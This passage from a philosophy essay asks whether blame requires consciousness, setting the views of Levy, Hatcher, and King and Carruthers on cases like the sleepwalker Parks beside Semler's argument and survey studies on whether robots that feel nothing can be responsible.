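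A puppy can learn to stay off the sofa because its owner scolds it, even though it doesn't understand the rule. The severed spinal cords that learned to avoid shocks, and the program that charges a car when electricity is cheap, respond to penalties or prices with even less understanding. The fanatic, by contrast, understands the threat perfectly, but it doesn't influence him. A man who drives a getaway car because a robber is holding a gun to his head understands the law, and a harsh enough penalty might change his mind, but few people would say he deserves the penalty.

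So penalties can probably influence an agent without conscious experience, unless the spinal cord and the program feel something. Whether such an agent could understand a threat depends on what understanding requires. At the least, the agent must be able to connect the words with its own choices, which is a matter of access. Whether it could deserve punishment is a moral question that experiments on deterrence cannot answer.

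### Checking an action against everything you value

The philosopher Neil Levy gives a reason to excuse Parks that doesn't depend on deterrence. He relies on global workspace theory. As Shepherd and Levy explain, broadcasting information throughout the brain lets a person assess an action and its likely results against her values, plans and projects. If Parks had been awake, his affection for his mother-in-law and his belief that killing is wrong could both have counted against picking up the knife. Because he was asleep, he couldn't take them into account. On Levy's view, Parks therefore lacked the control that responsibility requires, and the killing didn't express what he cared about.

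Levy applies the same standard to people who are awake. He thinks someone is directly responsible for an action only if she is aware of the facts that make it morally important. These facts must come to mind easily and must guide what she does. King and Carruthers discuss his example of a woman who forgets her wedding anniversary and arranges to go out with friends. While dressing, she chooses the necklace her husband gave her on their first anniversary. She seems to know unconsciously what day it is, but Levy would still excuse her for forgetting because she can't easily bring it to mind.

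King and Carruthers accept the workspace theory and agree that Parks was not responsible. But they think he is excused because sleep had shut down his values and his ability to make decisions, not simply because he was unaware. In people who are awake, unconscious processes still draw on values. At a party, you can be absorbed in one conversation and suddenly hear your name in another. You must have been unconsciously monitoring the other conversation and judged your name important enough to interrupt. In the same way, the woman may have unconsciously registered the date and ranked it below the evening she was planning. If so, her forgetting does reflect how much the anniversary matters to her. Then, as most husbands would agree, a crisis at work would be a better excuse than a fantasy football league.

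This is a good objection to the idea that only conscious processes can express a person's values. It is less useful for judging real cases, because we rarely know whether the forgotten fact ever became active in someone's mind. King and Carruthers admit this, and add that one failure of attention doesn't prove that the woman cares too little about her marriage. They also accept the unsettling consequence that a parent who leaves a child in a hot car may have failed to show proper concern at that moment, even if the parent is devastated afterwards.

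### Hatcher's argument from control

Michael Hatcher also thinks that blame requires consciousness, but he argues for it from what it means to be a person instead of from theories of the brain. In outline, his argument is this:

1. People can be blameworthy only for responding, well or badly, to a reason that they represent in some way.
2. Only persons can be blameworthy.
3. So blame requires responding to reasons in a way that only persons can.
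4. Persons are rational beings, so what sets their responses apart is that the reason is available for them to reason with.
5. To be conscious of a reason is to have it available in this way.
6. So blame requires responding to a reason of which one is conscious.

The kind of control in the first premise is very modest. Hatcher allows that even an automatic door might have it when it opens for a pedestrian. Parks had it too, since he must have represented the position of his car on the road. But on Hatcher's account, that information was not available to Parks's reasoning.

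Hatcher's requirement is easier to meet than Levy's. Hatcher describes a thief called Zac, who takes a bag he believes belongs to a poor widow. Zac's only motive is an unconscious wish to impress his dead father, who admired boldness. The widow's poverty makes him hesitate but doesn't stop him. Levy's standard would excuse Zac, because the widow's poverty, which he is aware of, isn't what drives him. Hatcher holds that Zac can be to blame because he was conscious of a reason not to take the bag and took it anyway, and this seems right.

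Hatcher can apply the same idea to forgetting. Alessandra collects her children from school on a hot day, gets drawn into a long dispute there, and forgets the dog in the car. When she shut the car door, she knew that the dog was inside and that the day was hot, which gave her reason to make sure she would remember. Hatcher can blame her for not doing so.

The third premise may not follow from the first two. In most elections only adults can vote, and voting requires marking a ballot, but adults don't have a special way of marking ballots. Similarly, blame might require being a rational person and responding to a reason, without requiring the person to be conscious of that reason. Hatcher could answer that Parks was still a rational person while he slept, so what excuses him must be how he acted that night. That is a fair point, but King and Carruthers can make it too, since they say that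 he acted without his values.

Another objection, inspired by Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, is that only persons can represent moral reasons, even unconsciously, so responding to one would be enough. Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who protects Jim, a man escaping slavery, although he believes he ought to turn him in. She thinks Huck deserves praise for responding to something about Jim that he doesn't recognise as a reason. Hatcher replies that the objection works only if we arbitrarily restrict what counts as a moral theory.

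None of these writers' arguments depends on the agent having experiences. Levy uses "consciousness" to mean access consciousness, Hatcher takes no position on how his kind of consciousness relates to experience, and King and Carruthers think the feel of experience is arguably irrelevant to responsibility. So even if Levy or Hatcher is right, an agent that felt nothing might still be to blame for what it did.

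### Could a robot that feels nothing be to blame?

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness but argues that it doesn't need experience. She imagines philosophers and engineers trying to build a robot that is a moral agent without making it feel anything. The robot would need to act intentionally, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand why those reasons matter.

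Semler argues that none of these abilities requires feeling. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, or want a marker to write on a whiteboard, without the belief or desire feeling like anything. If a robot's faster route would injure a bystander, the robot could treat that as a reason to take a slower one. It could also know that people in pain want the pain to stop and that causing pain is wrong. If it harmed someone, it could explain what it had done wrong and offer compensation.

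The claim that such a robot would understand the harm is the hardest to accept. The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that an agent needs some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, even if it hasn't felt every kind of pain. Semler replies that people's own experience often helps less than they think. Someone who has been sad may still not understand depression, and people can see why it is wrong to hurt an octopus without knowing what its pain is like. But everyone in these examples has felt some pain, and the question is whether an agent that had felt none could do the same. Semler admits that no such agent exists and that her claim is partly speculative.

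Semler notes that praise meant to make someone happy would be out of place for this robot. By the same reasoning, a punishment meant to make it suffer would fail, even if she is right that the robot can deserve blame. A fine could still change its behaviour if the robot gave weight to keeping its money.

Many people seem reluctant to treat unfeeling robots as responsible. In an experiment by Joshua Shepherd, participants read about a humanlike robot called Sal, who finds a wallet and either steals or returns it. Participants tended to call Sal free and responsible if the story said such robots really feel pain and emotions, but not if it said they don't.

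In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall followed this up with two studies of students. In one, 324 students read about either robots or humans who did the same things, such as crying out when a car door slammed on a hand. The students attributed less free will and responsibility to the robots. Those who thought the robots were conscious attributed more of both to them, but these students may have differed from the rest in other ways.

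In the other study, some of the 278 students were therefore told that the robots had real experiences, and others that the robots only appeared to. The robots described as conscious got higher ratings for free will, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.05), and their ratings for moral responsibility were not significantly higher. These results don't confirm Shepherd's finding about responsibility, so we can't yet say that people hold robots responsible only if the robots seem to feel.

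The difference in free will ratings seemed to depend on emotions. Once Nahmias and colleagues controlled for how strongly students believed the robots could feel emotions such as fear, guilt and pride, describing the robots as conscious made no further difference. Whether the robots could experience music or the smell of food didn't matter. Nahmias and colleagues suggest that people think a free agent must care about what it does, and that caring requires feeling. This is plausible, and close to what Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry say about rewards. But the students rated emotions and free will in the same survey, so some might have credited the robots with emotions because they already thought of them as free.

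Both descriptions also said that the robots behaved just like human beings, so the threat of a fine would presumably have been equally likely to stop a conscious robot and an unconscious one from taking a wallet. If students thought that only the conscious robot was free, it can't have been because they expected it to be easier to deter.
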